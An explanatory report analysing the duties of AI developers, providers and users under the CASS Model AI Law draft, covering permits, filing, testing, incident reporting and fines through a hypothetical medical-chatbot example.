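# Duties of AI developers, providers and users under the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law

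## The draft law, and who counts as a developer, provider or user

The Model AI Law is a draft, written by scholars, of a general artificial-intelligence law for China. Zhou Hui and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution in Beijing, published the first version in August 2023 and have revised it three times since. China has no general AI law, though the government has had one in its plans since 2023. The draft has no legal force, but it gives a fairly concrete idea of what such a law could require of companies.

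Version 1.0 has 73 articles. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) prints them in Chinese, with an English translation arranged by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The draft sorts everyone who deals with AI into developers (who build it), providers (who offer it to others) and users. A new AI authority, the National AI Office, would regulate the field. Article numbers refer to version 1.0 unless a later version is named.

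### Versions and legal standing

The first version came out of a CASS research project on AI ethics review. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, date it to 15 August 2023 and describe the drafts of this period as attempts by academics to influence the debate and give lawmakers something they could use. They list version 1.1, dated 7 September 2023, but don't say what changed. Version 2.0, dated 16 April 2024, added an expert committee on AI ethics, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in safety. The drafters also hoped to give companies a roadmap for compliance, according to their summary in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024).

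Version 3.0 dates from 28 June 2025. The accompanying description by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, mentions a "safe harbor" from liability for generative AI, support for small and medium-sized firms, protection for whistleblowers and clauses on the rights of end users, but does not give the wording of these provisions. Wang and colleagues are also listed among the thirty creators of version 3.0, so their account comes from insiders.

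No official AI bill had reached the legislature by the start of December 2026, as far as its published agendas show. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI Law on its 2023 and 2024 lists of bills to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese statutes. Its 2025 plan dropped that entry and kept a more general promise to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development". But the 2026 agenda includes plans to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. Huanqiu's *China to Speed Up Research on Comprehensive Legislation for AI's Healthy Development* (2026) reports that Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, repeated the point at a press conference.

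The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) names 34 bills for reading, none of them an AI bill. It lists AI in a lower category, among subjects on which the responsible bodies should continue research and drafting and which the Committee may take up if circumstances allow. The AI-related measures the Committee has handled are narrower. In August it reviewed a road traffic bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). In November it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

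One good precedent suggests that a scholars' draft could shape the eventual statute. Zhou Hanhua, also of CASS, led an expert draft of a privacy law in 2005, and Wang and colleagues cite the resulting Personal Information Protection Law as proof that experts influence Chinese lawmaking. But the legislature did not pass that law until 2021, and over sixteen years a draft is more likely to influence a law's general ideas than its specific provisions.

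In March 2024 Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and others published a rival to the Model AI Law, the Scholars' Draft, which omits the permit system at the centre of the CASS proposal. The editor's note to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a symposium in *Artificial Intelligence Law* with contributions from both camps, describes faster legislation as the mainstream academic view. Two years later, in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS's own Institute of Law and Dai Xin of Peking University proposed regulating sector by sector first and passing a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They still want the legal framework to define the responsibilities of developers, providers and users within three to five years. Since the Scholars' Draft also uses those roles, the division into roles is probably the part of the Model AI Law with the best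 chance of surviving in some form.

### Permit or filing

The rest of this report uses an invented example. Company A trains a foundation model, a broad model that others build applications on. Company B runs a medical-advice chatbot on A's model, and doctors at clinic C use the chatbot.

A and B first need to know whether their products are on the negative list. Article 23 requires a permit, meaning government approval in advance, for products and services on the list, and only a filing, which is a form of registration, for everything else. This differs from trade and investment policy, where a negative list usually leaves whatever is off it free of special rules. Article 24 requires the permit before development starts as well as before release, so A could not lawfully begin work on a listed model without one.

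The draft leaves the AI authority to write the list, publish it at least six months before the law took effect and update it periodically. Article 23 would require the authority to consider how important the AI is to the economy and society. The authority would also have to consider how much harm to national security, the public interest, individual rights or economic order would follow if somebody attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained or used the AI.

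B's chatbot shows a weakness in the second criterion. The criterion covers the harm an intruder could do by changing the chatbot's advice on doses, but not the more ordinary danger that the model gets a dose wrong by itself. The authority might still list medical chatbots by stressing their social importance or by reading "illegal use" broadly, though the wording suits a power grid or a database better than a system that makes its own mistakes.

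Part of the trouble may come from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety (the system does not cause harm) and security (nobody breaks into it or turns it against the state). The draft uses the word throughout without separating the two meanings. The translators chose "security" where they saw cybersecurity, data or social stability, "safety" where they saw AI safety as scientists abroad understand it, and "safety/security" where they saw both. These are sensible guesses, but they can mislead. Article 26 requires a permit applicant to submit an "AI security assessment", and Article 39 requires a "safety/security evaluation". These look like two different exercises in English, but the Chinese uses one term for both, *anquan pinggu*, translated here as safety assessment. Likewise, a "security incident" in the English version need not involve a hacker. For B, either a run of dangerous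 answers or a data theft could be an *anquan* incident.

The Scholars' Draft avoids the choice between permit and filing. According to Wang and colleagues, it lets companies develop AI without prior approval and imposes heavier duties once the authorities have designated a system as "critical AI". Companies don't have to wait, but officials don't have to review a dangerous system before it exists. Requiring that early review is the main advantage of the negative list.

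### Three roles, and one awkward word

Article 71 defines the roles. A provider is anyone who offers AI, or technical support for it, either for commercial purposes or to the public, whether paid or not. A user is a person or organisation that makes use of AI "in accordance with its nature and usages". A developer is someone who engages only in research and development, such as designing algorithms, labelling training data, training and optimising models, and testing and deployment. The English translation blurs this definition because the term "refers only to" those who do such work, whereas in the Chinese the word for "only" (*jin*, 仅) applies to the activity.

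When company A sells company B access to its model, it is providing AI commercially, because the draft's definition of AI includes models and the interfaces through which companies offer them. A is therefore a provider. But it now does more than research and development, so on a literal reading it is no longer a developer. That would be absurd, because Article 43 places special duties on developers of foundation models. A would escape those duties by selling access to its model, while a laboratory that trained a large model and never offered it to anyone would still be bound by them.

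The drafters can hardly have meant this. Article 43 itself assumes that foundation-model developers can have customers, since it requires them to stop serving those who seriously break the law. Article 7 suggests a better reading, because it makes those who develop, provide and use AI answerable for each activity separately. On that reading, a company's role depends on the activity, so A has a developer's duties for its training work and a provider's duties for its sales. The word "only" was perhaps meant to spare pure research outfits the provider's duties. A company that stood to lose under this reading would still argue for the literal text, but an official bill could prevent that by deleting the single character for "only".

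The definitions settle other cases more clearly, though not always sensibly. B is a provider towards C and a user towards A. If B tunes A's model on medical records, it is optimising a model, which is a developer's activity. C is a user while its doctors consult the chatbot. If C put the chatbot on its own website for patients, even free of charge, it would become a provider because it would be offering AI to the public. A university that gives away a trained model is a provider for the same reason. A contractor that labels data for A counts as a developer even if it never sees the model. A hospital that trains a system only for its own wards falls between the definitions. It does more than research but doesn't offer the system to anyone outside, so on a strict reading it is only a user of the system it built.

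Under Article 2, the law also covers AI development, provision and use outside China that affects, or may affect, China's national security or public interests, or the rights of its people and organisations.

The definition of a user also has a gap. Someone who uses a voice-cloning tool for fraud is arguably not using it in accordance with its purposes, and so is not a "user". Version 3.0 did not close this gap, because its definition, as quoted by Liu and Ma (2025) in *The Normative Sources of the Duty of Care for Users of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is word for word the same as version 1.0's.

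### What users owe, and what they can expect

Version 1.0 places few specific duties on users. The general principles require them, like everyone else, to keep AI under human supervision and control (Article 4), take the measures needed for *anquan* (Article 5), explain the purpose and effects of the AI they use (Article 6), and treat people fairly (Article 8). Article 14 is somewhat stricter and forbids generating banned content, harming other people's health or infringing their privacy. The chapter on obligations has general rules for developers and providers and a section for each, but no section for users. The general fines cover only developing and providing. A user who breaks the rules mostly faces an entry in a credit record, plus any police or criminal penalties that apply under other laws.

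Clinic C must therefore be fair and careful, but version 1.0 does not specify what being careful involves. It does not require the clinic to train its doctors on the chatbot, to check the chatbot's answers before acting on them, or to tell B when the answers look wrong. Wang and colleagues write that the Model AI Law sets out specific duties for "developers, providers, and users". This overstates how specific version 1.0 is about users, and the drafters' own summaries of versions 2.0 and 3.0 mention only the obligations of developers and providers.

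Liu and Ma propose to fill the gap by putting heavier duties on professional users whose use carries high risk, including medical institutions. Such users would follow the system's instructions, have trained and competent staff supervise it, control the quality of the data they feed in, warn the provider and stop if a risk appears, and keep logs for at least six months. These duties closely follow those that the European Union's AI Act places on professional users, which it calls "deployers". A clinic could meet most of them at modest cost, and they would catch errors when a doctor is about to act on them. The Scholars' Draft goes some way in the same direction. According to a translator's summary in the English version of Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the text specifies when users, too, are liable for misuse.

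Liu and Ma report that Version 3.0 exempts personal and household use from the law altogether. They think this exemption is too wide, because ordinary people with easy access to the tools make most of the harmful deepfakes. They have a point, but victims would still have a remedy. The Civil Code already forbids individuals to forge another person's likeness with such technology, and existing rules require users to label AI-generated content that they post on online platforms. An exemption from duties seems right for somebody at home asking B's chatbot about a rash.

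In version 1.0, rights are scattered among the provider's duties. Before users start, they should be told that they are dealing with an AI, roughly how it works and where to seek redress. They can ask for an explanation when the stakes for individuals are high, and the provider should normally tell them if something goes badly wrong. Most of these rights belong to the user. When a doctor at C types in the question, the user is the doctor or the clinic. The patient whose treatment depends on the answer has no role in the scheme and appears only as an "affected" individual who may claim compensation.

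The end-user clauses of version 3.0 might improve on this, but that depends largely on how they interact with the household exemption, which Liu and Ma report without quoting. If the law does not apply to personal use, a patient who consults the chatbot from home could lose a user's rights as well as the duties. B would still be a provider and have to inform the people it serves, but it is less clear whether the patient could insist on being informed. An official text would be better if it exempted private individuals only from the duties.

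## Before release: permits, filing, testing and risk records

A company must test its product, manage its risks and carry out an ethics review before release, whether or not the product is on the negative list. If the product is on the list, the company must also wait for a permit. Otherwise, it can launch first and file afterwards.

### The unwritten list

Version 1.0 does not name any products that belong on the list. Two contributors to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum that accompanied the translation, objected to this omission. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought that exactly what the list included would decide whether the law balanced innovation and safety well, and noted that the draft does not explain how the list relates to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold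 back the technology, which the drafters wanted to avoid, and added that the draft gives no details or criteria for the list.

Shi goes slightly too far, since Article 23 does contain two criteria, importance and the potential harm from attack or misuse. But both are very loose, because almost any widely used system is important to the economy and a determined attacker could do harm with most of them. The article sets no thresholds and does not require the authority to consult companies or give reasons. Article 32 helps a little by letting anyone with doubts about listed activities ask the authority for an explanation. B could ask whether an entry such as "diagnostic software" covered its chatbot, though the authority only has to answer "promptly".

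In the 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Zhou Hui defended the choice of a list. The drafting group feared that a system of risk grades with unclear boundaries would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. A list avoids this once it exists, because a product is either on it or not. But the authority would still have to grade risks to write the list, and companies would face the same uncertainty until it had finished.

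The rival Scholars' Draft puts more detail into the statute. Zhang Linghan, writing in the same symposium, defines its "critical AI" as AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. These categories are also broad, but B could guess from them that medical advice counts. The Model AI Law could include similar categories and keep its permit requirement.

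Later versions of the Model AI Law keep the list. The drafters launched version 3.0 at a legal forum in March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *A New Approach to AI for Good* (2025). This version adds a "policy adaptability assessment", which, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, would require officials to check new and existing rules against the current state of the technology. The assessment could keep the list current, but it does not settle what should be on it.

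Companies would have six months' notice of the first list, but Article 73 only requires the authority to publish later revisions in good time. If the authority added medical chatbots to the list while B's was already on the market, B would immediately need a permit it did not have. Version 1.0 has no grace period, and an official bill would need one.

The name "negative list" can also mislead, because a company with a permit may go ahead despite the list. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the forum, described the listed firms and services as "off-limits". Article 59 uses the same name for something closer to a blacklist. It lets the authority list foreign organisations and individuals whose AI activities harm China's national security, public interests or citizens, and restrict or ban their AI work in China.

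### The permit route

If medical chatbots are on the list, B must meet the conditions in Article 25. It must be a legal person established in China and headed by a Chinese citizen. It needs specialist staff for quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance, and its systems for quality management, data security and ethics review must be sound. It also needs technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funds. Under the Chinese text, the staff must be "suited to the risks", a phrase missing from the English version. A small company with a modest product could use that phrase to argue for a small compliance team.

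The nationality conditions bar foreign companies from doing listed work in their own name. Read literally, they allow a foreign-owned subsidiary to apply if it is incorporated in China and has a Chinese head. A regulator can more easily hold a local company and its head to account, but neither condition makes a product safer. The conditions also fit badly with the law's reach beyond China's borders, because a foreign laboratory whose listed model affected people in China would need a permit it could not apply for. If A were such a laboratory, it could not lawfully supply B, even if B's own application was good.

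Article 26 lists what B must submit, which is mostly proof that it meets the conditions above. B must also show how its management systems work in practice, summarise the logs of its technical safeguards (mistranslated in the English version as "daily summary records") and attach a safety assessment report. But Article 24 forbids B to begin development without a permit, and Article 71 counts testing as part of development. So B may not test its chatbot until it has a permit, and it cannot get the permit without a report that would normally rest on tests.

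The authority could solve this problem by accepting logs from B's earlier products along with an assessment of its plans, but a start-up has no earlier products. A better solution would be to split the permit in two, much as drug regulators approve a clinical trial before they approve sales. B would get a development permit based on its plans and a provision permit based on its test results. The draft already mentions permits for development "or" provision, but Article 26 requires the same documents for both.

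Once the authority accepts the application, it has ten working days for a preliminary review of the papers. If they are complete, it must decide within 45 days of acceptance and give written reasons if it refuses. It can extend this period once, by ten days, so B should have an answer within 55 days. But Article 27 sets no deadline for supplying missing papers and no consequence for a late decision. A might have to wait longer, because Article 52 requires a separate security review for work that may affect national security, and the authority would set the time limit for that review itself.

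A permit brings extra duties. Articles 42 and 50 require developers and providers of listed AI to keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and carry out safety assessments. Technical documentation shows an outsider how a company built and tested its system. B's file might cover the medical records it used for tuning, its design choices and how often the chatbot got a dose wrong in tests. A quality management system is a company's internal rules on who checks the work, who approves changes and what happens when somebody finds an error. Providers must also make sure humans can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs on its own.

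The documentation and the quality system must both meet "the requirements of this law", but the law never states those requirements. An annex to the EU's AI Act lists what such documentation must contain. Until the authority issued a similar list, B would have to guess what was required.

The permit specifies its duration and scope, and the draft sets no standard term. Under Article 29, B must apply again if it goes beyond the scope, or if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the AI's risks. Read literally, this includes changes that reduce the risks, so B would need a new permit for an update that corrected dosing errors. The draft does not specify whether B could release the update while it waited. B could also need a new permit when A releases a new version of its model, since that might change the chatbot's behaviour without B doing anything.

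China's 2026 rules on companion chatbots have a more workable test. According to Conventus Law, large providers must complete a safety assessment before launch and again after "material" changes. The Model AI Law could adopt the same "material" threshold and exempt urgent safety fixes.

B may apply for renewal six months before the permit expires, and it must display the permit number prominently on its product. The authority may suspend the permit if B breaks the law and then has a major safety incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties. It may revoke the permit if B fails to correct the problems in time, or has another incident or penalty after the suspension.

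### The filing route

If medical chatbots are not on the list, B can launch as soon as it has done its testing and reviews. Under Article 44, it must then file within ten working days of launch. The filing must include B's contact details, the product's name and form, the field of use, the types of algorithm, a safety self-assessment and the text B proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, the authority has 30 working days to register the product, issue a number and publish the filing. If something is missing, the authority must tell B within ten working days.

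| Stage | Chatbot on the list | Chatbot not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Before B tunes A's model | B applies for a permit and waits up to 55 days from acceptance | B can start at once |
| Before launch | Testing, bias checks, risk management, safety assessment, ethics review, plus technical documentation and quality management | Testing, bias checks, risk management, safety assessment, ethics review |
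| Two weeks after launch | No filing needed | Last day for B to file |
| Eight weeks after launch | No filing needed | Last day for the authority to issue a number |

Both routes can therefore involve about eight weeks of waiting. B waits for a permit before it has built anything, but if it only has to file, the chatbot is already answering doctors' questions during the wait. Public holidays or missing documents would make the wait longer.

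The gap does not make the chatbot less safe, because filing is not an approval. Under Article 45, registration depends on whether the papers are complete, and officials do not have to judge the quality of the self-assessment. The delay does cause a smaller problem under Article 35, which requires B to give users its filing information before they start, because B would have no such information for up to eight weeks.

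The ten and thirty working days match the periods in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. But Wang and colleagues describe the Cyberspace Administration of China's existing algorithm registry as stricter. Providers of certain recommendation, deepfake and generative systems must register before they offer a service. By August 2024 the registry held more than 2,500 algorithms. Version 1.0 does not repeal the existing rules, so a company could have to register the same product twice, once before launch and once after. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who contributed to the DigiChina forum, expected overlapping filings and assessments to make compliance harder to organise.

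Version 1.0 would also produce far more filings than the present registry, because it covers every provider whose product is not on the list, including a university that gives away a small model. Version 2.0 narrows the duty. Zhou Hui explains in the 2024 symposium that providers would file only if they had reached a certain number of users, and that pure research and development would need no filing. Most of the reduction would come from the user threshold, because Article 44 of version 1.0 already applies only to providers and the research exemption therefore changes little.

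Zhou Hui does not give a figure for it. The companion-chatbot rules are a possible model. Conventus Law reports that they require a safety assessment to be filed once a service has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. User numbers are a sensible measure of a service's influence on public opinion but a poor measure of medical risk. B might serve only a few hundred doctors, who together treat many thousands of patients. Under a threshold like this, B would need neither a permit nor a filing unless the negative list covered its chatbot.

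### Testing, bias and risk records

Article 33 requires developers and providers to test AI before they release it or put it into use. It lets the company choose the tests, the pass mark and the tester. In the English version, the tests are meant to prevent "AI security risks associated with network data", which would cover a leak of patient records but probably not a wrong dose recommended by a medical AI. The Chinese text puts "network data" and "AI" side by side without a connecting word, so it can equally mean the risks of both. The broader reading is more plausible because the same article requires AI to work safely and as intended throughout its life. On that reading, a company whose AI recommends doses should test them before release.

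Article 37 divides the duty to prevent harmful bias between developers and providers. Developers must address it when they process and label training data, design models and test them, while providers must manage the product's inputs and outputs. If most of B's medical records came from large city hospitals, B would have to check, as a developer, whether the chatbot gives worse advice for rural patients and, as a provider, keep monitoring its answers after release. The article does not define harmful bias or require companies to measure it, so a company could formally comply with fairly superficial checks.

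Article 38 requires providers to identify, assess and control risks before release and during use. They must take account of the setting, the audience and the state of the technology, and keep records of this work for at least three years. Developers must have their own risk management system covering design, data collection, training, choice of model and testing. They must also share their records with providers as far as they can without disclosing trade secrets.

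Companies could look for a method in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that a national standards committee released in September 2025. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that the framework refines an earlier classification of AI risks and adds principles for grading them. If those principles prove usable, the drafters will have a weaker case for preferring a list to risk grades.

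The paragraph on developers appears to end with a mistake. In both the Chinese and English versions, it repeats that "AI providers" should keep risk records for three years, where one would expect "developers". As a result, a company that only develops models must hand over records that Article 38 does not require it to keep. The sentence could mean that the provider should store the records it receives from the developer, but this would not help if the developer had none. Changing "providers" to "developers" would solve the problem.

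Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thought the duty to assist would stop developers from using contracts or the pretext of business secrets to avoid responsibility. That seems optimistic, because the draft protects trade secrets in the same sentence that requires the sharing. A could withhold the results B most needs, such as the kinds of medical question its model often gets wrong, and the draft has no procedure for settling the dispute. Such a procedure could let the authority see the full records and decide what B needs to know.

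Three years is also short compared with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The draft does not specify when the three years start. If they run from the date of each record, B could destroy its pre-release assessments while the chatbot was still in use.

### Safety assessment and ethics review

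Articles 39 and 40, each one sentence long, require developers and providers to carry out safety assessments and ethics reviews "in accordance with relevant national regulations", so what a company has to do depends almost entirely on other rules.

The existing rules on safety assessment mostly concern influence over the public. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, explains that providers of recommendation algorithms must file and carry out a safety assessment if their services can sway public opinion or mobilise society. The rules on deepfakes, which also cover generated text, extend filing to companies that supply the technology. A chatbot open to the whole public could easily fall under rules of this kind, but one that only advises doctors might not. Article 39 might then place no extra duty on B, although B would still have to do the self-assessment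 that goes with a filing. Regulators might catch dosing errors more reliably if they treated the chatbot as a medical device.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, listed in Kim's *AI Regulation by the Chinese Government* (2026), gives more guidance on content by setting basic security requirements for generative AI services. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. Wang and colleagues point out that following a recommended standard can still help a company legally, either by creating a presumption of compliance or by serving as favourable evidence in court. This gives B a good reason to use the standard, but B would also need medical tests.

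Ethics review has changed more since 2023. The government consulted on draft rules specific to AI in August 2025, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), and issued the final trial version in April 2026. According to CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development*, the industry ministry and nine other departments issued the measures, which apply to research and development that may put health, public safety, human rights or the environment at risk. They would probably cover B's work on medical advice.

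Some projects also need a review by outside experts. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* names three types on the high-risk list: AI that can mobilise public opinion, AI that makes highly autonomous decisions and AI that is deeply integrated with humans. A chatbot that leaves the decision to a doctor would probably not need this review, but one that prescribed drugs by itself might. Companies must submit proof of their ethics review when they file an algorithm. The system is still being developed, and in May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in the regions that host national AI pilot zones, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports.

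The new measures make Jason Zhou's question about the negative list more pressing. China now has an official list of high-risk AI for ethics review, and the Model AI Law would add a separate list for permits without linking the two. A product could be on only one list, or it could be on both, and two sets of officials or experts might then examine the same risks. Version 3.0 would extend ethics review throughout a system's life, so the overlap might continue after release.

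Companies already complain about this duplication. In the 2024 symposium, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, reports that companies struggle to tell where the assessment of large models ends and ethics review begins. Cheng proposes a unified system with clearly designated regulators. B could then keep its test results, bias checks and risk records in a single file for every reviewer to use. The Model AI Law could create such a system, but Articles 39 and 40 leave the two procedures separate.

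## After release: informing users, audits, incident reports and penalties

Once doctors at clinic C start using the chatbot, company B has to keep them informed, store logs, audit the service and report serious problems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, and the developer mainly has to help.

### Notices, labels and explanations

Article 35 requires B to tell people before they start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is clear from the context. B would have to tell a patient who messages a clinic's "online nurse", but probably not a doctor who logs in to a product sold as an AI adviser. B must also describe the chatbot's purpose, basic principles and main mechanism, and tell users about their rights and how to seek redress. B must make all this understandable to children, old people and disabled people, with some allowance for the product's setting and audience.

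The same article requires a prominent label on synthetic content and leaves the details to national rules. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, now require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. For a chatbot, a notice in the chat window is enough, but an answer exported as a file must also carry a label. It is unclear whether the measures cover a service sold only to clinics. If they do, the label on a printed treatment plan may be the only way a patient learns that AI drafted it, because Article 35 requires notice only to the person who interacts with the AI.

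If a product greatly affects an individual's rights and interests, as a medical chatbot surely does, Article 36 lets users demand an explanation of how it reaches its decisions and complain if the explanation is unreasonable. The article sets no deadline, and B may take account of the risk, the setting and the state of the technology. The state of the technology matters because even developers can't fully trace why a language model gave a particular answer. B could still show a doctor which medical guideline the chatbot had used and how often it gets similar questions wrong. But a much vaguer description would probably satisfy the article, which covers only the process and methods behind the product's decisions.

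Patients may separately be able to use the Personal Information Protection Law, which already lets individuals demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, though it may not help when a doctor makes the final decision. In the DigiChina forum in 2023, Hunter Dorwart knew of no case in which the authorities had enforced that law's provisions on automated decisions. A second right to an explanation would also need enforcement to achieve much.

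A provider can't explain the inner workings of a model it bought, so Articles 35 and 36 require the developer to cooperate. Qiheng Chen argued for this division of labour in the same forum. Providers carry most of the duties because they put the product on the market, but some duties depend on information from the developer, such as how the algorithm works and what risks the model carries. China's 2023 rules on generative AI treat both developers and providers as "service providers", and Chen saw the draft's clearer separation as major progress.

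The argument is convincing for A and B. B knows that doctors will ask about children's doses, and A knows what data it used to train the model. B is in a stronger position here than with risk records, because Articles 35 and 36 contain no exception for trade secrets. But B again has no procedure for forcing A to answer, so it would want the details in its contract.

### Logs, audits and shutdown

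Article 47 requires B to train its staff regularly, set internal rules on data security, risk and quality, and protect the system against errors and attacks. B must also keep the logs its service generates automatically. A useful log would record the doctor's question, the chatbot's answer, the time and the version of A's model, so that B could reconstruct an error later. Article 33 requires this kind of traceability, but the draft sets no retention period for logs, so B could delete them after a month and still claim to have kept them.

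Article 46 would require every provider, however small, to audit its input data, models and outputs at least once every two years and check whether its service complies with the law. China's data protection rules set the same interval, but only for companies that handle the personal information of more than 10 million people. Article 46 does not require an outside auditor or publication of the results. It also does not require developers to open their models to a provider's auditors, although separate rules would require foundation model developers to help.

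B might switch the chatbot to a new version of A's model several times in the two years between audits, so auditing after each major change would probably catch more errors than auditing at a fixed interval.

To close the service, B must publish its plan and its users' rights 30 working days (about six weeks) in advance (Article 48). If A closes the model that the chatbot runs on, B would get the same notice as A's user, which may be too short. Unless B had a replacement ready, it would have to announce its closure on the same day as A to give its own doctors full notice. If the chatbot was on the negative list and the replacement changed its risks, B would also need a new permit, and the 55-day wait could last almost two weeks longer than A's notice period.

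After closing, B has 30 working days to delete the personal information of its users, the doctors. Patients' records fall under a vaguer duty to deal with leftover data, training data and models as national rules require. If B deletes these records too, it may destroy the evidence of a wrong dose within six weeks, although an injured patient normally has three years to sue. An official bill should require B to set aside records that a patient may need in court.

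### A dosing error under Article 34

Suppose that A's model sometimes misplaces a decimal point, and the chatbot advises a doctor at C to give a child ten times the right dose. The doctor has no duty to tell B, since Article 33 only encourages people to report flaws, but does so anyway. The companies must then take these steps:

1. B acts immediately, for example by blocking questions about doses. It informs the doctors who use the chatbot and reports to the authority.
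2. B notifies A promptly.
3. A immediately assesses whether the problem arose during development.
4. If it did, A immediately warns the other providers that use its model, such as a company with a pharmacy app, and suspends or withdraws the product until it has solved the problem.
5. The pharmacy company immediately controls the risk in its own app.

If A found the flaw first, it would fix what it could and notify B, and B would then inform the doctors and the authority.

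B's report must cover how the incident happened, how far its effects reached, what B has done, what users can do to limit the harm, and how to contact B. On the first day, B may not know that A's model caused the incident, and the article does not require a second report once B finds out.

B doesn't have to tell the doctors if its measures can effectively prevent substantial harm to users, though the authority can order B to tell them if the authority sees a danger. B must still report to the authority either way. The exception makes sense if B corrects the error before any doctor has seen a wrong dose. But it refers only to harm to *users*, and here the users are the doctors, not the child who takes the drug, so B could argue that no user was in danger. Extending the exception's test to harm to anyone would rule out that argument.

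The duty to suspend is the harshest part of the article. In the Chinese text it appears to fall on A, and it applies whenever the assessment finds "problems or risks" from development, however small. Read literally, the article would make A cut off a translation service and a homework tutor because of an error about doses. Since every large model has some known flaws, A could hardly keep any model on sale. The next sentence of the article supports a milder reading, because it requires the other providers to control the risks in their products, which would be largely unnecessary if A had already switched everything off. An official bill could limit the suspension to the affected uses or let A return to an earlier version of the model.

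Only providers have to report to the authority. A is also a provider, so both companies would probably report. But a laboratory that only does research would not have to report, even if its model caused damage during testing. A developer is often the first to see that several products share a fault, so it should have to report too. The whistleblower protection in version 3.0 might help uncover some hidden cases.

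After an incident, the authority may summon the company to a meeting, as Chinese regulators often do. Under Article 54, the authority can demand an explanation, repairs or a compliance audit by an outside firm. B may keep the chatbot running if it promises to fix the problem by a set date and can effectively prevent harm in the meantime.

### Reporting deadlines

Version 1.0 sets no deadline in hours or days for any of these notices. It requires B to inform users "in a timely manner" and refers to national regulations for the rest. It also doesn't define "security incident", so B can't tell whether one wrong dose counts or only a series of them.

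The closest existing Chinese rules are the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a relatively serious incident within one hour, and most other companies within four. The measures cover harm to networks, systems, data or applications that also negatively affects the country, society or the economy. A theft of B's patient records would qualify if it was large enough. B's dosing error is harder to fit under this definition because the system may have been working normally in technical terms. The four-hour deadline might therefore not apply to it, even though speed matters a great deal in such a case.

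California and New York allow more time to report incidents. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, the deadline is 15 days under California's SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 shortens this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it covers only developers of the most powerful models, and its critical incidents are events such as catastrophic harm or an injury that follows from losing control of a model. METR describes the RAISE Act as otherwise quite similar.

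| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Does one wrong dose count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law 1.0 | Providers | None in hours or days | Unclear |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Normally not |
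| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours | Probably not |

The Model AI Law could thus cover ordinary accidents that the other rules mostly miss. To gain this advantage, an official bill would have to define an incident by harm to people as well as to systems. It could require a short first notice within, say, 24 hours when lives are at risk, and a fuller report once the companies know the cause. Four hours may be enough to report a data theft, but B could need longer to tell a flaw in the model from a doctor's typing error.

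### Fines

Article 61 has two tiers of penalties. For an ordinary breach, the authority orders B to correct the problem, issues a warning, confiscates any illegal gains and can halt the service. It fines B only if B refuses to correct the problem. B then pays up to RMB 1 million, and the managers responsible pay between RMB 10,000 and 100,000 each. If the circumstances are "serious", which the draft does not define, B's maximum fine rises to RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and each manager pays between RMB 100,000 and 1 million. B could also lose its business licence.

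Suppose A has annual revenue of RMB 20 billion and B has RMB 300 million. Four percent of revenue is RMB 800 million for A and RMB 12 million for B. The draft does not specify whether the percentage or the flat amount of RMB 50 million prevails. If the higher limit applies, B could pay up to RMB 50 million, a sixth of its revenue. If the lower one applies, A could pay no more than RMB 50 million, or 0.25% of its revenue. The two limits are equal at a revenue of RMB 1.25 billion.

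The Personal Information Protection Law has the same ambiguity, with 5% instead of 4%. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, applying that law and two others, fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over RMB 8 billion, more than 4% of the previous year's revenue. The regulator evidently did not treat RMB 50 million as a limit for large companies. It is less clear what a small company like B would face, and an official bill should settle this.

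When setting a fine, the authority must consider whether the company reported the breach, limited the damage, managed its risks properly and followed relevant standards (Article 62). This gives B a good reason to report early.

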